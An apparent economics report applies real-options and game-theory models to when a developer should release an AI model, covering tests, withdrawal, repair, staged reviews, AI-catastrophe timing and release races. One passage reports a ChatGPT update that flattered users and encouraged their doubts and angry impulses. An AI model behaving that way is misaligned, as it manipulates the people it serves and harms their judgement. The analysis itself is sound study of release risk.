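Releasing now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Never releasing is worth nothing, so releasing now is the better of the two immediate choices.

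Now suppose the developer can run a perfect test that takes one quarter. The developer releases the model if it is sound, gaining 92, and otherwise withholds it and loses nothing. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 92, or 82.8, which is 42.8 more than releasing immediately.

If the test is uninformative, the developer will release the model at the end of the quarter anyway, for the same reasons as today. Waiting is then worth 0.92 × 40, or 36.8, which is 3.2 less than releasing now. The developer is equally unsure in both cases, so the difference of 46 in the value of waiting comes entirely from what the test reveals.

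The value of 40 depends on the developer's own estimate of the chance of a flaw, because no traded asset pays out when a particular model turns out to be flawed. A colleague who put that chance at 0.2 would value an immediate release at minus 20, and the two could not use a market price to settle their disagreement.

### How good the test has to be

Most tests catch some flaws but not all. Let p be the chance of a flaw, q the share of flaws that the test catches, L the loss from releasing a flawed model, d the share of value that survives the delay, and N the value of releasing now. Assume that N is positive and that the test raises no false alarms.

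A developer that waits will avoid the loss L whenever the model is flawed and the test catches it, which happens with probability p × q. Everything else turns out as it would have done today, except that it comes later. Waiting is therefore worth d × (N + p q L), and it beats releasing now if

d p q L > (1 − d) N

The left side is the expected harm that the test prevents, and the right side is the cost of the delay. In the example these are 46q and 3.2, so waiting is better if the test catches more than about 7 percent of flaws.

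That bar is low because the loss is five times the gain and a quarter's delay costs only 8 percent of the value. If the delay cost 30 percent, the test would have to catch about 34 percent of flaws. The rule also assumes that delay shrinks the harm of a flawed release along with the gain from a sound one. If only the gain shrinks, by the same 8 percent, the bar doubles to about 14 percent.

The value of q also depends on what counts as the test. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI had paused internal use of a model after monitored use by its own staff revealed behaviour that its existing tests had missed. Supervised internal use can therefore raise q, but it exposes the company to the risks of using the model before that information arrives.

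**False alarms.** Let a be the share of sound models that fail the test, and G the gain from releasing a sound one. If the developer withholds every model that fails, it sometimes gives up G for nothing, and the rule becomes

d [p q L − a (1 − p) G] > (1 − d) N

If a test catches half of flaws, waiting is better as long as the test fails fewer than about 24 percent of sound models. If it fails 10 percent of them, waiting is worth 0.92 × (40 + 25 − 9), or about 51.5.

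If the test's false-alarm rate is above about 28 percent, it has no value, because the developer would release the model even after a failed test. A failure would still leave the chance of a flaw below one in six, the point at which a gain of 100 and a loss of 500 balance. OpenAI's review of GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, did bear on a decision. The company chose not to release the model over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

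If N is negative, the model looks too dangerous to release now, and the developer compares waiting with never releasing. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.3. Releasing now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500, or minus 80. A perfect test makes waiting worth 0.92 × 70, or 64.4. A test that catches only half of flaws doesn't help, because a model that passes still has a 17.6 percent chance of being flawed, and releasing loses value on average when that chance is above one in six. Without false alarms, the test has to catch more than 80/150, or about 53 percent, of flaws before it can be worth running.

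The cost of delay no longer appears in this condition. A developer that was not going to release the model loses no revenue by testing it for another quarter, but it still has to pay for the tests and guard the weights.

Together, the two cases give the range of flaw probabilities in which waiting has a positive advantage. With a test that catches half of flaws and raises no false alarms, that range is about 2.9 to 28.6 percent. Below it, the model is so likely to be sound that the delay costs more than the test saves. Above it, even a pass would not justify a release. Martzoukos and Trigeorgis find a similar zone for investments whose owner can pay to learn. Outside that zone, the investment is already too good or too bad for the information to be worth its price. The zone narrows as learning gets more expensive or less informative.

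### Withdrawal as a substitute for waiting

So far, a flawed release has cost the developer 500 whatever it did next. If the developer instead hosts the model, notices the flaw quickly and withdraws the model after losing only 50, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50, or 85. Waiting for the perfect test is still worth 82.8, which is now 2.2 less than releasing immediately.

The put adds 45 to the value of releasing. Damodaran gives a similar example in which Airbus considers a joint venture that would lose 20 million dollars on average. Its partner offers to buy Airbus out for 400 million at any time in the next five years. That put is worth about 73 million, so the venture with the put is worth about 53 million, and Airbus should go ahead.

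*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) explains that a company that invests today gives up a call, its right to invest later, and acquires a put, its right to sell what it has built. The call is a reason to wait, and the put is a reason to invest now. More uncertainty makes both more valuable, so it can push the decision either way. High uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to delay a product that the company can take back.

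In the example, an immediate release beats waiting for the perfect test only if withdrawal keeps the expected loss below 72. If withdrawal limits the loss to 50 when it works and leaves the full 500 when it fails, it must work in more than 95 percent of cases. If the test catches only half of flaws, withdrawal must still work in more than 81 percent of cases.

Some flaws meet that standard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. Users noticed the behaviour in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI had an older version ready to replace the update.

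A flaw that helps someone plan an attack is different, because the harm may come months after the conversation and the developer may never connect the two. A developer that has published the weights has no put, so the lattice for an open-weight release should keep the loss at 500, even if hosting the same model would have capped it at 50.

### When somebody else bears the harm

The figures of 85 and 82.8 can also arise in a less reassuring case. Suppose nobody can withdraw the model and a flaw still does 500 of harm, but the developer bears only a tenth of it, or 50. Releasing now is then worth 85 to the developer and waiting 82.8, so it releases.

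For society as a whole, releasing now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 82.8. By releasing now, the developer gains 2.2 but reduces the total value to society by 42.8. The developer's calculation would not show this problem, because it would be identical to that of a company that really could limit the harm to 50. Anyone reviewing such a calculation therefore needs to know why the loss is small.

The developer would wait if it bore more than 14.4 percent of the harm. In this example, a liability rule that raised its share from 10 to 15 percent would change its decision from releasing to waiting, even though others would still bear most of the harm.

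This calculation also credits the developer with the whole gain of 100, but users usually get part of the benefit. If the developer collects only half of the gain and bears a tenth of the harm, releasing now is worth 40 to it and waiting is worth 41.4, so it waits. The timing depends on its share of the harm relative to its share of the gain. Private companies may not always release too soon. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a model of a software company that can repair its product after release, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

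Commey's model of AI release also separates a laboratory's interests from society's in the same way. In it, harm depends on the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, and a large gap may do disproportionately more damage than a small one. The harm figure of 500 in the example therefore depends on more than the AI model itself. It could fall during the delay if defenders use the time to prepare, or rise if attackers obtain a substitute first.

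### Learning and repairing

Suppose the developer can repair any flaw it finds, within the same quarter and at no extra cost. It will then have a sound model at the end of the quarter in every case, and waiting is worth 92.

Part of that value comes from learning and part from repairing. The table separates them.

| What happens during the quarter | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| No useful test and no repair | 36.8 |
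| Perfect test, no repair | 82.8 |
| Perfect test, then repair if needed | 92 |
| Repair of any flaw, without a test | 92 |

Delay alone lowers the value from 40 to 36.8. The perfect test adds 46, because the developer can withhold a flawed model. Repair adds another 9.2, because the developer can fix that model and release it. People who argue for delay often write as if time spent on safety work always produced both gains.

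The last row shows why they need to be separated. If the developer can add a safeguard that would remove the flaw, it gets the full 92 without learning whether the flaw exists, so a test would add nothing. The value of the test therefore depends on what else the developer can do.

Zhang and Esposito prove two results that fit this pattern. If repair cannot respond to what an evaluation finds, even a perfectly accurate evaluation is worth nothing before subtracting its cost. The same holds if repair is free and the company has the capacity to repair everything. Between those extremes, the findings help the company use limited resources, as when it can make only one of two possible repairs and needs to know which fault is worse. In their setting, the agent is already in service and the company can respond only by repairing it. A developer that has not yet released its model can also withhold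 it, which is why the perfect test is worth 46 here even when nobody can fix the flaw.

Testing regains some of its value when repairs are costly. If a repair costs 20 in today's terms, repairing the model without testing it leaves a value of 72. Testing first and repairing only a flawed model leaves 90, because the developer pays for the repair only one time in ten.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which the chance of a good outcome rises with the time spent on safety research, and immediate deployment almost guarantees a bad one. Under that assumption, delay has a large benefit even if nobody makes a decision at the end of it. The paper does not price the option to wait, leaving that to future research.

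Repair also changes the comparison with withdrawal. When withdrawal caps the loss at 50, releasing now is worth 85, so a quarter that includes a perfect test and a repair is worth 7 more. But a developer that can repair a flaw before release can often repair it afterwards. Suppose it releases now, withdraws the model if a flaw appears, spends a quarter on the repair and then releases the model again for a gain of 92. Releasing now is then worth

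0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (92 − 50) = 94.2

and the advantage of waiting is negative again.

Software companies face this choice with every product. *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that the ability to patch gives a vendor a reason to release a buggier product earlier, because it pays for the patch once and can then send it to every customer. Hosting seems to strengthen the effect. In the model of *Patching the Cloud*, a vendor that hosts its software releases it earlier and with more defects than one whose customers run it themselves, even though the hosting vendor bears more of the cost of those defects.

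*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which a company releases a product earlier and keeps testing it after launch. The product has more bugs on the day of release but may fail less often over its lifetime. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a hosted model early, but it assumes that the developer will find the flaw before it does much damage. Withdrawal depends on the same assumption.

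### More than one review

A developer that has completed one review can decide to run another. Suppose that each review takes a quarter, catches half of the flaws that earlier reviews missed and raises no false alarms. Nobody can repair or withdraw the model, so a flawed release again costs 500. The lattice of beliefs begins like this:

```
Now        After one review     After two reviews

           Fails: 100%
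10%                             Fails: 100%
           Passes: 5.3%
                                Passes: 2.7%
```

A failed review ends the process, because the developer then knows that the model is flawed and withholds it. If reviews could raise false alarms, the developer might continue after a failure. The paths could then meet again, as they do in the bond lattice, because a pass followed by a failure would leave the developer with the same belief as a failure followed by a pass.

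Suppose the developer can run at most four reviews. Backward induction starts after the model has passed all four, when the chance of a flaw is 0.7 percent and releasing is worth 95.9. One quarter earlier, the developer compares releasing at once with the discounted value of running the fourth review, allowing for the small chance that it will find a flaw. The developer then repeats the comparison at each earlier node. Each value below is measured at the date of its node.

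| Reviews passed | Chance of a flaw | Release now | Review again | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40 | 65.6 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 68.4 | 75.1 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 83.8 | 83.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 91.8 | 87.6 | −4.2 |

The developer should run two reviews and release the model if it passes both. Passing the second review lowers the chance of a flaw to below 2.9 percent, and below that level another review of this kind isn't worth the delay.

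The developer can check the answer by valuing each fixed number of reviews from today:

| Number of reviews | Value today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 59.8 |
| 2 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 65.2 |
| 4 | 62.2 |

The first review adds 19.8 to the value and the second adds 5.8. The third still catches flaws, but too few to justify another quarter's delay. Compared with stopping after two reviews, running a third lowers the value by only 0.4, whereas releasing with no review lowers it by 25.6. If delay shrinks the gain but leaves the harm at 500, three reviews give a slightly higher value than two, at 63.8 against 63.7. The result is therefore much firmer on whether to run a first review than on exactly when to stop.

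Engineers have long used the same reasoning to decide when to stop testing ordinary software. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes a standard version in which a program contains an unknown number of faults and testing finds them at a steady rate per fault. Fixing a fault usually costs much more after release than before it, but every extra week of testing delays the product, so the best release date balances the cost of later fixes against the cost of further testing and delay. If testing or delay is very expensive, the best choice in this model is not to test at all. If faults in use are very expensive compared with the usefulness of the system, the best choice is not to use the system.

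Both calculations assume that further testing keeps finding new flaws. A second review that repeats the first one's tests may catch none of those that remain. The developer would then have waited another quarter and ended up with the same 5.3 percent, and its plan would be worth 55.0 today instead of 59.8. Repeating the same test for four quarters is worth less than running it for one, so a developer that proposes a longer delay needs to explain what the later reviews will examine that the earlier ones did not.

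## Models of one decision maker who learns by waiting

In the release example, delaying by a quarter lets the developer run a test of known quality. Economists have long studied the more general question of when to delay an irreversible step. The models below have a single decision maker, so no rival can act first.

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, separately analysed choices such as whether to build on a natural area. A society that preserves the area can still build later, but it can't undo the damage once it builds. If people will learn more about the area's value, preserving it has a benefit that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, even for a society that doesn't mind risk.

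### Why only bad news rewards waiting

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the argument to business investment. A company should commit to an irreversible project now only if

cost of delay > chance that news will reveal a mistake × average size of that mistake

Suppose a factory costs 100 to build this year and 104 next year. By next year the company will know whether the factory is worth 130 (probability 0.9) or 50 (probability 0.1). Ignoring interest, building now gains 22 on average. Waiting gains 0.9 × (130 − 104), or 23.4, because the company won't build if the factory is worth only 50. The rule gives the same answer. Delay costs 4 but avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × (104 − 50), or 5.4, from building a factory worth 50, so waiting is better by 1.4.

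If the good outcome were worth 300 instead of 130, building now would gain 175 and waiting would gain 176.4, still a difference of 1.4. A company that builds the factory now still benefits if the news is good, so only the possibility of bad news gives it a reason to wait. Bernanke concludes that a company may be right to defer a project with a very large expected profit while going ahead with one that is barely profitable.

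This result depends on delay costing a fixed amount. In the release example, delay costs a share of the model's value, so waiting costs more when the gain from a sound model is larger.

Bernanke also shows how the value of waiting falls as evidence builds up. He represents an investor's knowledge as an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of success. Each piece of good news adds a white marble. This raises the estimate from 50 to 67 percent for an investor with one white marble out of two, but only from 50 to 52 percent for an investor with ten out of twenty. The second investor therefore has much less reason to wait for the next piece of news.

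### The threshold for investing

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how much better than its cost a project must be before someone should commit to it. One of their examples is a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. The government can postpone the canal for as long as it likes, but it can't repair the park afterwards. The value of the canal changes at random, and the government should build once that value reaches β/(β − 1) times the cost. This is the launch threshold from the first section, and β is the larger solution of

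½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

where r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value and δ is the cost of delay, as a share of that value per year. If r and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2. β is then 2, so the project should be worth twice its cost.

| Interest rate | Cost of delay per year | Volatility per year | Invest when value reaches |
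|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.0 times the cost |
| 4% | 50% | 20% | 1.04 times the cost |
| 4% | 50% | 100% | 2.04 times the cost |

Fast obsolescence almost removes the premium for waiting, as the second row shows. The premium returns in the third row because the value could now easily double or halve within a year. A product that ages quickly is therefore worth holding back only if the uncertainty about it also resolves quickly.

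The 8 percent a quarter in the release example is about a third of the value per year, which at 20 percent volatility gives a threshold of only 1.07. Waiting does so well in that example because one test can show within a quarter whether the model gains 100 or loses 500.

The right to invest in a project later can be valuable even if investing today would earn nothing. McDonald and Siegel consider a project whose value equals its cost, with an interest rate of 2 percent and volatility of about 14 percent. The right to invest later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. If the project's value falls by 5 percent a year on average, the right is still worth 6.3 cents. They also let the value drop to zero without warning, as when a rival brings out a better version. A higher chance of this works like a higher interest rate and lowers the threshold for investing.

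### Learning by waiting

In these early models, news arrives as time passes, whatever the investor does. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the same assumption about AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

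Nobody knows whether the disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. Suppose the chance that a disaster is coming is 10 percent at first, and that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a rate of 20 percent a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 3.9 percent. The best plan is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage, and to speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

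Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. Take a sector that produces 1 a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would also do damage of 1.6 a year, for a net loss of 0.4. Each year there is a 0.5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves the sector unable to switch back. Future output is discounted at 5 percent, the old technology grows by 1 percent a year and the new one by 2 percent. The expected loss from using the new technology this year is then

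0.005 × [1/(0.05 − 0.01) + 0.4/(0.05 − 0.02)] = 0.19

The first term in the brackets is the old output the sector would permanently give up, and the second is the net loss it would continue to incur. The new technology adds 0.2 a year, slightly more than the expected loss, so the sector should use it.

If the new technology grew by 4 percent a year instead, the damage would also grow faster. The second term would triple, raising the expected loss to 0.325, and the sector should wait. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the benefit, because most of the benefit from a fast-growing technology comes far in the future. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

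The result holds only if damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities and, after a disaster, outweighs its benefits in every sector. If some sectors would still gain on balance after a disaster, faster growth can justify faster adoption there. Growing damage is a reasonable assumption for deliberate misuse, since a more capable model is more useful to an attacker. It is less convincing for a flaw such as flattery, which may do no more harm in a more capable model.

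### Learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They say they chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use.

Joshua Gans changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If people discover AI's harms only by using it, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner and lets regulators respond. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. For example, users of the flattering version of ChatGPT noticed within days a fault that had not stopped its release.

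The disagreement is therefore about where information comes from. A developer can learn about a dangerous ability while holding the model back if the ability will show up in laboratory tests, but it may learn very little from a longer delay if the harm comes from how millions of people use the model.

A company often learns both as time passes and as it scales up a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways. It chooses in each period how far to scale up and can never scale back down. The two kinds of learning can't always be separated, because some side effects become visible only after enough time at a large enough scale.

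The company may also bear too little of the harm or collect too much of the gain, and it may know more than its regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo address these problems with an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator works out how far it would itself scale up the technology, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. The cap rises when the regulator becomes more confident, and the company is free to stay below it.

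Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule guarantees society a better result than the cap, whatever the company knows and however little of the harm it bears. The regulator's worst case is a company that knows nothing more than the regulator does, and the cap holds that company to the regulator's own best plan. A company usually stays below the cap because it has seen bad news or expects that it might. Since society bears at least as much of the harm as the company does, that caution benefits society too.

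A regulator could also use taxes that vary with scale, but may later have a reason to abandon them. If the technology can operate at only a finite number of scales, the speed limit is the only rule that gives the same guarantee and the regulator would never want to replace.

The proof doesn't determine how high the cap should be. The regulator still has to estimate the chance of harm and how quickly it will learn, just as the developer does in the release example. The model also assumes that nobody can reverse an increase in scale. This assumption fits published weights better than a hosted AI model.

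Koh and Sanguanmoo then add repair, meaning that a harmful technology can become safe over time as institutions adapt or researchers develop safeguards. They assume that a larger scale never makes repair easier. A speed limit is still the best rule, but the regulator now has two reasons to keep it low at first.

A limited release is the simplest way to combine the two kinds of learning. In the release example, suppose that only use, not testing, can expose the flaw. The developer could give the model to a tenth of its customers for a quarter. If this revealed any flaw at a tenth of the harm and avoided a tenth of the cost of delay, the plan would be worth 78.5, compared with 40 for releasing to everyone and 36.8 for waiting without learning anything.

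*Pilot Early, Commit Late* finds that, for a firm adopting AI, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than the pilot costs, so high uncertainty alone doesn't justify one.

### Waiting without learning

A developer may also go a long time without a release for reasons unrelated to learning. In Buhai's model of release timing, the long gaps between upgrades arise because each upgrade has a fixed cost. The company already knows its own technical standing, but it lets small changes build up until an upgrade is worth that cost.

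The company also decides how often to publish test results. Buhai predicts that they will become less frequent and less varied just before a major release, then jump at the release. Debt should have little effect on the timing of cheap patches, because a new owner could easily reverse them if the company failed. It can distort the timing of the more expensive pivots, but only up to the cost of reversing one.

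In Buhai's model, a company goes quiet before a major release even though it isn't running a safety review, so a long silence is weak evidence that a developer is being cautious and using the time to learn.

### When delay costs lives

The models so far measure the loss from delay in money, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it in deaths. He asks when humanity should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, if the launch might kill everyone but might also lead to a cure for ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but may die before one arrives.

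He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97 percent. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be about 33 percent.

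The choice of date depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone and r the rate at which p falls. Each year 2.5 percent of people die. Bostrom's model implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p > 0.025 × (1 − p) − 0.0007

The left side is the yearly fall in the risk of a fatal launch. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded, with a small credit for the life people enjoy in the meantime. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch once it is below 18.6 percent. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives these waits, in years:

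| Risk if launched now | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

At a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is longest when progress is fairly slow. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point, but the deaths from waiting are equivalent to about 1.2 points, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, most of it is gone within two years. Very slow progress justifies a long wait only when the starting risk is very high.

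Bostrom then varies how he values future life, starting from the case with a wait of 9.4 years. Discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Aversion to risk lengthens it again, and Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once.

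### The short pause before launch

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Bostrom expects rapid progress once they can examine a superintelligent one and use it in their work, then slower progress as they run out of easy problems.

In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year just after the system is ready and 25 percent a year in the next phase. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent and finally to 2 percent. Under the simple rule above, waiting is worthwhile at the 70 percent rate whenever the risk is above about 2 percent. That threshold rises to about 8 percent at the 25 percent rate, 32 percent at the 5 percent rate, and 54 percent at the 2 percent rate. Many starting risks therefore justify only a short pause, and the best pause usually lasts months or a few years.

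Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, people should even speed up development to reach the phase of rapid safety progress sooner. The argument depends on that phase existing and on decision makers stopping when they reach it.

These calculations fix the length of the pause in advance. Bostrom also considers a version with tests, in which the starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

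By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Bostrom solves the problem by backward induction, as in the bond lattice, and gets a rule for when to launch rather than a fixed date. Tests always raise the plan's expected value, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch.

### Whose lives count

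Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting standard. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, although in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he argued that those interests could justify very long delays if the delays made extinction less likely.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom objects that this choice largely produces the conclusion. He cares about future generations, and he doubts that most people would trade even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. In some of Bostrom's cases, an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 95 percent, because safety research makes no progress and waiting would gain nothing.

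A small change in the standard can greatly change the length of the wait and the risk at launch. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve the chances of later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6.3 percent instead of 18.6 percent.

Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. Older people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. Haggstrom replies that this still covers only people who already exist. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

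Bostrom notes that p could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Under his basic calculation, the certain death of half of humanity would then be as bad as an even chance that everyone dies. Anyone who cares whether humanity survives would regard the chance of extinction as much worse.

Bostrom says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy. Haggstrom thinks this caveat is inadequate, because policymakers may act on the conclusions anyway. The objections are strong enough that developers should not use the table to set a real launch date, but they don't affect the formula's relationship between the speed of safety progress and the best wait.

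### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction. In the simplest version, a planner chooses the number of years once, at the start. The planner should run the AI until

value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

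Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times a person's annual consumption today. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives while they have more to lose by dying. If the AI brings 10 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner should stop when the multiple reaches ten.

How soon the planner stops the AI depends on how quickly the benefits of extra consumption diminish. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity has a 67 percent chance of surviving. If the benefits diminish faster, so that well-being has an upper limit, the planner stops after 4.5 years and the chance of survival is 96 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never starts in either case. As Acemoglu and Lensman note, Jones's answer depends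 crucially on aversion to risk and on whether well-being has such a limit.

The tolerable risk is much higher if AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom's model is an extreme case, in which almost all of the benefit comes from longer lives.

An extension of Jones's work that Bostrom cites lets the economy keep growing without AI and lets safety research lower the risk during a pause. Its first results suggested that a pause was worthwhile in only a few cases. According to a correction in August 2025, the program had stopped searching too early, and pauses were worthwhile in more cases.

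The length of the best pause depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose the AI brings 30 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the economy grows by 2 percent a year without it, and each year of pause cuts the yearly risk by about a tenth. In the case where the benefits of consumption diminish faster, the best pause is about 14 years at a discount rate of 2 percent and about five years at 4 percent.

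### Conditions, signs and magnitudes

These models are useful for identifying when a change makes waiting more or less attractive. Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about whether to speed up adoption, but a developer can investigate the source of their disagreement by checking whether its tests find the faults that users later report.

The direction of an effect may depend on another assumption. In Bostrom's model, discounting the future always delays the launch if life afterwards is no better than life today, but can bring it forward if life afterwards is much better. McDonald and Siegel find that greater volatility raises the investment threshold when investors are risk-neutral, but that risk aversion can reverse this effect.

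The models can't determine magnitudes, such as how long to wait. With a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the rate of safety progress from 1 to 10 percent a year lengthens the best wait in Bostrom's model from zero to 9.4 years. He doesn't estimate that rate, but tabulates results for values from zero to 99 percent.

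## Models with rivals

The issuer of the three-year bond can wait a year before calling it, and no other company can use up that right, because the contract gives it to the issuer alone. If a competitor calls its own bonds, the issuer can still redeem this one at 100.

A developer's right to release its model is also exclusive, as long as nobody steals the weights. But much of what a release earns depends on being ahead of other developers, and no contract protects a lead. If a rival releases a comparable model first, the developer can still release its own, but the right to do so is worth less.

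McDonald and Siegel allowed for rivals by including a chance that a project's value drops to zero without warning. This treats a rival's release as a random event that the developer's plans don't affect. But a real rival is making the same calculation as the developer, and it may hurry because it expects the developer to hurry. Acting early because a rival might act first is called preemption, and analysing it requires game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

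### How a race uses up the value of waiting

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave the standard account in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Suppose, for example, that two companies could each build a hotel on a small island. Construction gets cheaper every year, so the first to build would gain 5 if it built now, 10 in one year, 20 in two years and 30 in three. Delay beyond three years would cost more than it saved. The second to build would gain 10 in every case.

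A company without a rival would wait three years and gain 30. With a rival, each company would rather build after two years and gain 20 than wait for the third year and risk coming second. But each can work out that the other is thinking the same, so each would rather build slightly earlier. This continues back to one year, when building first gains 10, no more than building second.

Nothing in this example is random, so neither company wants to build before the first year is over. In *option games*, which combine such races with real options, the value of the project moves unpredictably. *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014) points out that it is then far from obvious that both players will wait until the race begins, and that each player's willingness to wait needs its own proof. The player who comes second may also have an option left, since it can choose when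 to enter the market.

Steven Grenadier found in *Option Exercise Games* (2002) that competition can erode the value of waiting so much that firms invest at close to break-even. In the first section's example, a firm with no rivals launched its product once the product was worth twice the launch cost. With enough competitors, it would launch once the product was worth barely more than that cost.

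Competition can also lengthen a delay. Helen Weeds, in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), studied two firms that can each start research towards the same patent. Starting first doesn't guarantee the patent, because nobody knows how long the research will take. Depending on the conditions, either one firm preempts the other or both wait even longer than a firm without a rival would, because neither wants to set off a race.

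Suppose the research costs each firm 30, and the patent will be worth either 180 or 20, with equal probability. Both firms will learn which in a year. If one starts now, the other follows at once and each has an even chance of winning, so starting now gains each firm 50 − 30, or 20, on average. If both wait, they start only if the patent is worth 180. Each then gains 90 − 30, or 60, half of the time, which is 30 on average. Going first is worthwhile only if the head start raises a firm's chance of winning above 60 percent.

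Starting a training run resembles this patent race, because a rival has months to respond before anyone has a product. Releasing a finished model is more like the hotel, because the first developer to release gains its lead that day. Rivals should therefore find it easier to hold off together on training a model than on releasing a finished one.

### A race in which everyone shares the catastrophe

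In all of these models, the loser of the race loses only money. David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that could do all human cognitive work. If the AI is unsafe, the catastrophe hurts both equally, whichever one deployed it.

Let V be the value of the AI if it is safe, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each side, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The two payoffs are

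leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. A player deciding whether to lead or follow compares the two lines, so this cost cancels out. Leading is better once V exceeds

preemption threshold = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

A player that asked instead whether deploying was worth more than nothing would have to count the catastrophe. It would deploy only once V exceeded

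survival threshold = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

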